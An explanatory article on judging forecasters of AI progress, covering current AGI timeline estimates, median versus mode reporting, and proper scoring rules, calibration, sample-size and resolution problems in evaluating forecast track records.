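# How to judge forecasters of AI progress: scores, track records, revisions and scenario exercises

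## What an AI forecast claims and why it is hard to check

A forecast of AI progress, which forecasters call a timeline, is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a named ability. Most public timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most cognitive work as well as people do, though nearly every forecaster defines it differently. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these dates. As of November 2026, the dates are still decades apart, and the event that would show which is right, the arrival of AGI, has not happened.

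### The current spread

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is at the late end of the range of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month. For the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated in April and May how likely AGI is before 2100 and, if it comes, in which year it will arrive. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour. The median expert put an 80% chance on AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 25% chance on its arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier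 forecasting tournaments, also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median arrival year of 2047 if it comes.

In early 2026, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its users' forecasts, was about 2033. That figure comes from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND. Language models did the primary drafting, while researchers directed and checked them, so the review is more useful as a guide to the surveys and models behind it than as an authority in its own right. The review describes the Metaculus definition of AGI as a lower bar than many others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a survey of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives a more mixed assessment, because the definition includes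 robotics, where progress lags, but leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas. A system could therefore satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes timelines and scenarios. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also put a 35–65% chance on "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, arriving before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's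 No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Some of this spread comes from differing definitions. A system that takes over research inside one company could exist well before anything that LEAP's panelists would accept as AGI, since they also require a commercial product at a limited price. But top-expert-dominating AI requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, while the median LEAP expert's two answers together imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The price and availability requirements might account for a few years of that gap, but the rest looks like real disagreement about what will happen.

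### What a complete forecast contains

Checking a forecast later requires a defined event, a rule for resolving it (settling the question once the outcome is known) and a probability for each date. LEAP's question has all three. Under its rule, AGI exists when more than half of the panelists agree that it does. The wording is still slightly inconsistent, because a footnote in the same post describes the milestone as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile.

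The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on the report, points out that this prediction comes with no definition. Two fair-minded graders could look at the same systems a year from now and disagree about whether it came true.

Several other terms recur in AI forecasts:

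- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the large surveys of AI researchers: unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- An automated coder is the AI Futures Project's milestone for full automation of coding, which comes earlier than AGI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, place it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
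- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, on which people compare AI systems.
- A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series. In May 2026 it measured about three hours at 80% success for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

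Forecasters themselves mix these up. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in their summary as machines that outperform humans at every task, but in a later chapter as systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The second is much easier to achieve, so a forecaster could reasonably date it many years earlier.

They are more useful for another confusion, between three different events: an ability existing in some laboratory, companies using it widely, and the economy visibly changing. Computer scientists tend to forecast when the ability will exist, and economists when the economy will change. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both prove right.

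What people can measure also differs from what they want to know. Time horizons are measurable, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to grade them, and that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it handling much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. If he is right, a forecaster could predict benchmark results perfectly and still be wrong by years about when an automated coder will arrive.

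### The most likely year, the median and the mean

Newspapers usually print a single year. Suppose a forecaster believes that some milestone will arrive in one of nine years, with these invented probabilities:

| Year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Running total | 20% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% |

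The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is 2030, the first year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mean, which weights each year by its probability, falls late in 2034. All three summarize the same forecast. A journalist who writes that this forecaster "predicts 2027" is reporting only the mode, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the milestone will not come that year.

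The mean is sensitive to the latest dates in the forecast. Moving the last 5% of the probability from 2070 to 2170 makes the mean five years later but leaves the median unchanged. If that 5% is assigned to "never", the mean is undefined. This is a good reason to quote medians, ideally with the earlier and later quartiles.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people during 2027, and many readers took the title as the date the writers expected. In November 2025 the writers added a note that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the medians when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for Eli Lifland.

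The same post also criticizes press coverage of the group's next model. Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared the old modal year with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date is a different statistic from the mode, and it can also differ a lot from the model's median date. Suppose there are two consecutive, independent delays, each with a 60% chance of lasting one year and a 40% chance of lasting eleven. Each has a median of one year, so running the model on medians gives a total of two years. But both delays are short only 36% of the time, and the true median of the total is twelve years.

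LEAP's 2050 date needs similar care, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. That condition has an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (80% times 50%). If we draw a straight line between the published quartiles, the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are rough, because the product of two medians may not match any panelist's view.

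### One event, not yet observed

Disagreements among experts can sometimes be resolved by checking their forecasts against events. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts of the cold war contradicted one another on fundamentals. Tetlock collected checkable forecasts from a large number of experts and waited for the outcomes. His method works for politics because elections, wars and treaties happen often. It is harder to apply to the arrival of AGI, which will happen at most once.

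The milestone's arrival would also be only modest evidence about which forecaster is better. If the milestone in the table arrives in 2030, our forecaster will have given that year 10%, and a sceptic who spread his probability evenly over fifty years will have given it 2%. That favours our forecaster by five to one, which is about as strong as the evidence that a coin has two heads after it has landed heads two or three times in a row. If 2027 passes without the milestone, the sceptic gains only slightly, because he gave that outcome 98% and our forecaster gave it 80%.

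Track records can also mislead when an event is rare. Nuño Sempere, himself a forecaster, gives the example of pandemics in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it takes fifty years on average to occur, and until then a forecaster who says 0% has a better record than one who says 2%. Sempere also suspects that rules of thumb that work over months, such as "things will change more slowly than you think", may mislead over decades.

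Better definitions would not remove the disagreement. LEAP's panelists all answer identically worded questions, yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One question was whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less.

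### Forecasts that change what they describe

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of technology can affect what they predict. The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years. Chip makers and their suppliers wrote the doubling into shared roadmaps and planned their research to meet it. The prediction held for decades, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to Moore's foresight and how much to the industry's efforts to meet the target.

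Warnings about AGI may have had a similar effect. Sempere quotes a February 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for arguing that AGI could kill everyone. Altman thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping the AI company DeepMind find funding. This is only Altman's opinion, and perhaps partly a taunt, but the mechanism is plausible.

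A forecast can also prevent what it describes. If people learn that a risk is high, they may act to reduce it, so a low rate of disaster afterwards is weak evidence that the forecaster was wrong. Sempere notes that one can instead ask for the probability if nobody acts, but then the question can't be resolved once someone does act. Lifland and colleagues face this problem. Their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same post. If AI companies slowed down as advised and 2027 passed without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

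### The evidence that remains

In the meantime, most of the available evidence about a forecaster is indirect. Short-term questions about AI do resolve, and the results can show who has understood the recent pace of progress and whose probabilities are well calibrated. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were among those who had underestimated it most, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. A person's public predictions can show whether their understanding of the field helped them get specifics right, provided the grader also counts the misses. Revisions can show whether a forecaster responds to evidence or drifts in a direction he could have foreseen.

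Readers can compare the early chapters of a scenario with what has happened since, and a scenario can describe intermediate steps that a probability alone leaves out. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. When a question has no outcome yet, intersubjective scores compare a forecast with other people's forecasts, which may show who is well informed before anyone knows the answer. Combining many forecasts can show how much of their spread is noise that averages out, and comparing groups with different backgrounds can show whether they share errors that averaging would not remove.

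## Scoring rules and calibration

Once a question about AI has resolved, forecasters can be scored by comparing their stated probabilities with the outcome. The simplest method is to count how often each forecaster was right, but this can favor someone who always predicts the more common outcome. In 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 forecasts of whether a district would have a tornado in the coming hours. He had been right 96.6% of the time. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

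Finley did have skill. Tornadoes came on 28 of the 100 occasions he forecast them, whereas Gilbert estimated that blind guessing would have got fewer than two right. Finley's hit rate was still lower than that of someone who knew nothing and always forecast no tornado, because tornadoes were so rare that missing all 51 barely lowered the rate. As with Sempere's pandemics, anyone who has said every January that AGI would not arrive that year has a perfect hit rate so far.

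Hit rates also discard most of the information in a probability. Scorers usually count any forecast of 50% or more as a "yes". A forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance expects the same hit rate whether he reports 51%, 60% or 100%, so he has no reason to report 60%. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the standard vocabulary. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. The hit rate is proper but not strictly proper.

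Matters get worse under an obvious repair, which is to penalize the forecaster by the distance between his probability and the outcome. A forecast of 60% then receives a penalty of 0.4 if the event happens and 0.6 if it does not. If he believes the chance is q and reports p, his expected penalty is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). Whenever q is above one half, that penalty falls steadily as p rises, so a forecaster who believes 60% should say 100%.

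### The Brier score and the log score

Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to end this kind of gaming. He worked at the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters could find it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their marks than to work out the weather. His remedy was to square the distance. In its modern form, the Brier score for a yes-or-no question is

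(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The scorer averages this over all the questions. Lower is better: perfect foresight scores 0, saying 50% every time scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1. Brier's own formula added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores from older papers may need halving before anyone compares them with recent ones.

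It takes one line to prove that the Brier score is strictly proper. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for testing AI forecasters on prediction markets, give a short version. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, his expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so he does best by reporting his belief. Misreporting worsens his score, on average, by the square of the difference between his forecast and his belief. If he believes 60%, that is 0.01 for a forecast of 70% and 0.16 for a forecast of 100%.

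The log score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only where p equals q, where the expected score is at its maximum, so the log score is strictly proper too. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, and his average stays at minus infinity however well he forecasts afterward.

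There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery prove that one can build such a rule from any strictly convex function of the probabilities (one whose graph curves upward throughout). All of these rules reward honest forecasts, so choosing among them requires some other criterion, and the choice can change which forecaster scores best.

### When an unlikely event happens

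In one forecasting tournament, one group gave an AI milestone a 2.3% chance and another group gave it 8.6%, and it happened. These are the scores they earned, and those they would have earned if it had not happened:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | −3.77 | −0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | −2.45 | −0.09 |

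Both groups did terribly on the Brier score, the second slightly less so. The gap of 0.12 is what a forecaster would gain by moving from 50% to 64% on an event that happens. On the log score the gap is 1.32, almost twice the gain from moving from 50% to complete certainty. The log gap is larger because that score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and 8.6% is nearly four times 2.3%. The Brier score mostly reflects their difference, which is only six percentage points.

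Gneiting and Raftery relate this to decisions by a large number of readers, each of whom takes a precaution if the probability of the event is above a personal threshold. Someone whose precaution costs 5% of the loss it would prevent should act at any probability above 5%. The forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% lead to different actions only for readers whose thresholds lie between them. Using the Brier score amounts to spreading the thresholds evenly from 0 to 100%, so few fall in that gap. Using the log score amounts to giving a reader with threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 21 at 5% and only 4 at 50%.

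The choice of scoring rule should depend on what the forecasts are for. If they are meant to guide decisions about cheap precautions against disasters, even a small probability can justify acting, so the log score is more suitable. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, a difference that would barely show in an average over many questions. Their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9.

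*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how strongly this affects a mixed set of questions, using an example with 50 coin flips and 50 events that each have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no edge on the coin flips averages a Brier score of about 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but a modest edge on the coin flips, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better. A ranking by average Brier score therefore mostly reflects skill on questions with probabilities near 50%, and many of the AI questions people worry about most are not of that kind.

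The two rules differ less in which of two forecasts they rank higher than in how much weight they give the difference relative to other questions. If the first group had kept forecasting 2.3% and the second 8.6% on similar questions, and none of those events had happened, the first group would have made up for its one miss after 18 more questions on the Brier score and 20 on the log score. Both rules would therefore give the higher forecast the better average score if such events happen more often than about one time in twenty, but a single event can't show whether they do.

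### Scoring a forecast of a number or a date

Timelines give probabilities over many possible years, and scoring each year as a separate category can heavily penalize a forecast that was nearly right. The forecaster in the earlier example gives 20% to 2027 and smaller probabilities to eight later years, with a median of 2030. Those years include 2030 and 2032 but not 2031, so if the milestone arrives in 2031, his log score is minus infinity, even though he was very nearly right.

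The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for being close. Matheson and Winkler introduced it in 1976, according to the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Let F(y) be the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by date y, and let t be the date on which it does arrive. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ t})² dy

where 1{y ≥ t} is 0 before the arrival and 1 from then on. In words, the scorer asks of every date whether the milestone will have arrived by then, takes the Brier score of the answer, and adds these up over all dates. The result is in years, and lower is better. For someone who names one date with certainty, the CRPS is simply the number of years by which he missed.

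If the milestone arrives in 2031, the forecaster scores 1.8 years, even though his list leaves that year out. If it arrives in 2030, he scores 1.7, while a sceptic who spreads his probability evenly over the fifty years from 2027 scores 13.4. If it arrives in 2060, the forecaster scores 21.3 and the sceptic 5.6. The CRPS separates the two much more sharply than their probabilities for the exact year would. In the 2060 case, both gave the year itself very little probability, but the sceptic put far more on nearby years.

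A forecaster who gives any probability to "never" gets an infinite CRPS if the milestone arrives, because their F never reaches 1 and the integral grows without limit. Scorers can avoid this by fixing a last date in advance, such as 2100, and stopping the integral there. The score also depends on the arrival date t, so until the milestone arrives, scorers can compute only the part of the integral that covers past dates.

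### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for his other probabilities. Calibration is easy to achieve without knowing anything, though many people take it as the definition of a good forecaster. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) gives an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but only the first is useful. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

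Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that this difference becomes visible. The scorer first groups together all the questions on which the forecaster gave the same probability. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out the three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

- Calibration error is the squared gap between the probability stated for a group and how often the events in that group happened, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size.
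- Discrimination is the squared gap between how often events happened in each group and how often they happened overall, averaged the same way. It is large when a forecaster gives different probabilities to things that turn out differently.
- Base uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the overall frequency of the event. It depends on the questions alone, and every forecaster who answers them faces the same amount.

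Foster and Hart also mention a forecaster who has spotted the pattern in the rain but is timid about it, and says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. He is the interesting one:

| Forecast on odd and even days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

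The timid forecaster is badly calibrated, since it always rains when he says 75%, yet he is far more useful than the calibrated one who says 50%. A reader with his record could correct his forecasts by replacing 75% with 100% and 25% with 0%. Foster and Hart prove that a reader can make a similar correction for any forecaster, while the forecasts are still coming in. The reader replaces each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster said the same thing, and over a long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration error. No such correction can give discrimination to a forecaster who lacks it. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration, whatever the weather, by following a mechanical procedure that uses no meteorology.

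When a forecaster's record is long enough to correct for poor calibration, I think people judging AI forecasters should worry more about discrimination than about calibration.

 Records on AI are rarely that long, so in practice a reader has to tolerate some doubt about both.

Small samples can also make a good forecaster look miscalibrated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals, in which forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 succeeds. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But with five front-runners and at most one winner, that frequency could only have been 0% or 20%,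 so it could not have matched the forecast.

Murphy's decomposition shows that the forecaster who varied his probabilities gained more from discrimination (0.0019) than he lost to calibration error (0.0005). Both figures are zero for the forecaster who always said 1%. With a base uncertainty of 0.0099, their Brier scores are 0.0085 and 0.0099 respectively. The first forecaster's lead is much larger on the log score (an average of −0.032 against −0.056), as one would expect when the events are rare.

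Siegert notes two problems with using the split on real records. If a forecaster uses many different probabilities, each group holds only a few questions, so the frequencies are mostly noise. Scorers usually respond by grouping nearby probabilities, such as everything from 60% to 70%, but then the three parts no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

Siegert's other caution, which matters more for AI, is that the split measures discrimination against the overall frequency of the event, a poor baseline when there is a trend. His example is forecasts of European summer temperatures, which were rising over the period. The discrimination part of the CRPS was 0.079 degrees when measured against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 when measured against a simple forecast based on the previous year's temperature. Nearly half of the apparent skill could therefore be matched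 by using last year's temperature. Scores on AI benchmarks have much steeper trends than European summer temperatures, so a fair test of AI forecasters is whether they beat a line drawn through the recent results.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

Forecasters seldom answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they do, since otherwise a forecaster may have a good average just because the questions were easy. Suppose Anna averages 0.10 on questions where a sensible baseline forecast would have averaged 0.08, and Ben averages 0.20 on questions where the baseline would have averaged 0.24. Anna's lower average is better, but only Ben beat the baseline.

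A relative score makes this correction for each question by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from that of a baseline forecast made at the same time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the price on the prediction market Polymarket as their baseline, so someone who copies the market price gets a relative score of zero. A peer score uses the average score of everyone else who answered the question as its baseline. The forecaster can't control either baseline, so subtracting his score from it doesn't change his incentive to be honest.

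Dividing by the baseline's score is less safe. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which gives the forecaster's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. The baseline's score depends on what happens, so a given error is penalized more under some outcomes than others, and the forecaster can improve his expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from his beliefs. Allan Murphy found in 1973 that for the Brier score this advantage becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

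Relative scores also have weaknesses. Beating a crowd of beginners is easier than beating a crowd of professionals, so peer scores from two tournaments are not comparable unless the crowds are similar. Forecasters who answer late have an advantage because they have seen more news than the people they are compared with. Forecasters who choose their own questions can pick those on which they think the crowd is wrong, which takes skill, but not the same skill as giving good probabilities on whatever a government asks.

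Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading on prediction markets as a final test for AI forecasting systems. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object that trading profits also depend on timing, bet size and the trader's appetite for risk. They cite an experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. Every model lost at least 16% on one platform, while the average loss on another was about 1%. So large a gap suggests that returns depended on much besides forecasting skill.

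### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better, by 0.02 on the Brier score. This gap is not trivial. It is as large as the gap between someone who always knows the exact odds and someone who is always off by 14 percentage points. How many questions would it take to detect it?

The answer depends on how much the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores varies from question to question. If they give an event probabilities b and p, the difference is b² − p² when the event does not happen and 2(b − p) lower when it does. For an event with probability q, the standard deviation of the difference is therefore 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). If the forecasters disagree by 20 percentage points about events with a 50% chance, the standard deviation is 0.2 per question.

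Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.2/√n. For a gap of 0.02 to reach the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors, n has to be (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)², or about 384. With 384 questions, though, the test will miss a true gap of 0.02 about half the time, because the measured gap will fall below 0.02 by chance about as often as above it. Detecting the difference 80% of the time takes about 785 questions, or about 620 if the scorer decides beforehand to test only whether one particular person is better. Halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed.

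Hardly anyone has answered that many resolved questions about AI, but the more serious difficulty is that the questions are not independent. If progress in 2025 is faster than expected, it will be faster on mathematics, coding and several other benchmarks at once, and whoever expected fast progress will do well on all of them. If the score gaps on any two questions have a correlation of just 0.05, n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + 0.05(n − 1)) independent ones. By this formula, 384 questions are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and adding more questions would never bring the total above 20.

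Paleka and colleagues use a toy example to show what this does to a leaderboard. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, a long series of later flips will come up heads two-thirds of the time, and if it lands tails, one-third of the time. An honest forecaster who has not seen the secret coin gives heads a 50% chance on every flip and has an average log score of −0.69. A bold forecaster who always says 67% averages −0.64 if the secret coin landed heads and −0.87 if it landed tails, and one who always says 33% gets the reverse. The honest forecaster has the best expected score, since each bold one averages about −0.75 over the two cases. But in a long series the honest forecaster almost never wins, because one of the two bold forecasters will have guessed the secret coin correctly.

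Outcomes on AI forecasting questions depend partly on a shared factor, the general speed of progress over the period. A group that was confident of fast progress will rank first after a fast year, and the ranking can't show whether it had good reasons or would have forecast the same before a slow year. Todd's finding that superforecasters underestimated 18 months of AI progress is informative, but it is closer to one observation than to a separate observation for each question.

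Prizes for first place make this worse, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only in people who care about their expected score. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had arranged his answers to maximize his chance of winning. They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that someone who bet everything on one hidden factor has to be lucky repeatedly. For AI timelines this would take years, and some of the forecasts will have resolved by then anyway.

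### Wrong and ambiguous resolutions

All of this assumes that the questions are settled correctly. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or disputed decisions when settling questions, and that an automated system some of them built to settle questions by searching the web was wrong 1–5% of the time.

The log score is especially sensitive to grading errors because it heavily penalizes confident misses, the same property that makes it attractive for rare, high-stakes events. Suppose that a hundred unlikely events all fail to happen, but a grader wrongly records one of them as having happened. A forecaster who gave each event 0.1% gets a total log score of −7.0, and one who gave each event 3% gets −6.5, so the single error puts the worse forecaster ahead. On the Brier score, the better forecaster keeps a narrow lead, with 1.00 against 1.03.

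Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and each resolution has the same small chance of being wrong. A forecaster who refuses to go near 0 or 100% then gets a better log score than one who reports the true probability every time. If 5% of resolutions are wrong, the best cut-off is about 9% at one end and 91% at the other. They conclude that errors of this kind stop the rule from being strictly proper. I

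t is more exact to say that the rule still encourages honesty, but about the recorded resolution instead of the event. Someone who thinks that an event has a 1% chance, and that graders err 5% of the time, should expect a recorded "yes" about 6% of the time and say so. A reader who wants to know about the event itself then has to undo the adjustment.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem than clerical error for questions about AI, because their wording often allows two readings. LEAP's AGI question, for example, includes two standards of human skill. Two panelists with identical expectations could give quite different answers if they had different standards in mind, and their scores would wrongly suggest a difference in forecasting skill. When such a question resolves, a scorer can compute the results under each reasonable reading and check whether the ranking of forecasters changes.

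Deadlines create a subtler bias. A question such as "Will an AI system do this before 2030?" can resolve "yes" in 2026, but it usually can't resolve "no" until 2030. Among questions whose deadlines are still ahead, nearly all those settled so far will therefore have resolved "yes". Grading them inflates the scores of forecasters who expect everything soon. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one set used to test language models had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. They recommend scoring only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of grading. For AI timelines, that means leaving out early "yes" results until the question's deadline has passed.

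## Tournaments and surveys with resolved AI questions

The best evidence on how accurately people forecast AI progress comes from a few tournaments and surveys whose short-term questions have resolved. The organizers recorded everyone's answers before the outcomes were known, so nobody could leave out the misses later. But each study covers only a few years and at most a few dozen questions about AI.

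### How superforecasters earned their name

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament mainly about geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project, a team that Philip Tetlock helped to lead, recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate of them superforecasters. Sarma and colleagues cite the tournament as evidence that keeping score over time can identify people and methods that substantially beat a baseline.

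AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* illustrates how accurate the project's forecasters were. The project used Brier's original scale, on which someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 (0.16 on the modern scale). That was roughly the middle of the field. Someone who is always 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores about 0.13 on the original scale, close to the best superforecasters.

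This record doesn't tell us much about AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) points out that superforecasters are only about 1.5% of a self-selected group, and that tournament questions are far tidier than most real problems. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* finds surprisingly few studies that test generalist forecasters against specialists. The best of them found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The same review corrects a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The study behind that claim tested the project's best method of combining forecasts, so the method accounts for some of the advantage.

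### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a top-forty hit or beating the best players of the computer game StarCraft. The researchers estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year.

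Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, compared the survey's median answers with what AI systems had publicly done about six years later. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be done by then, and he judged that ten were. Their Brier score was 0.19. To check whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall, he recalculated the score as if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and again as if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Both scores were worse, at 0.26 and 0.27 (the post's summary and main text disagree about which is which). Randomly shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

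Readers soon disputed several of Levermore's verdicts. DeepMind's StarCraft program had beaten 99.8% of human players but not the very best, so he changed that task to "not done". He also accepted that AI systems could now explain their moves in games. These two changes brought the score to 0.21. Readers also disputed whether a chatbot could write a high-school essay that would get high marks. He calculated that the score would be 0.24 if it could.

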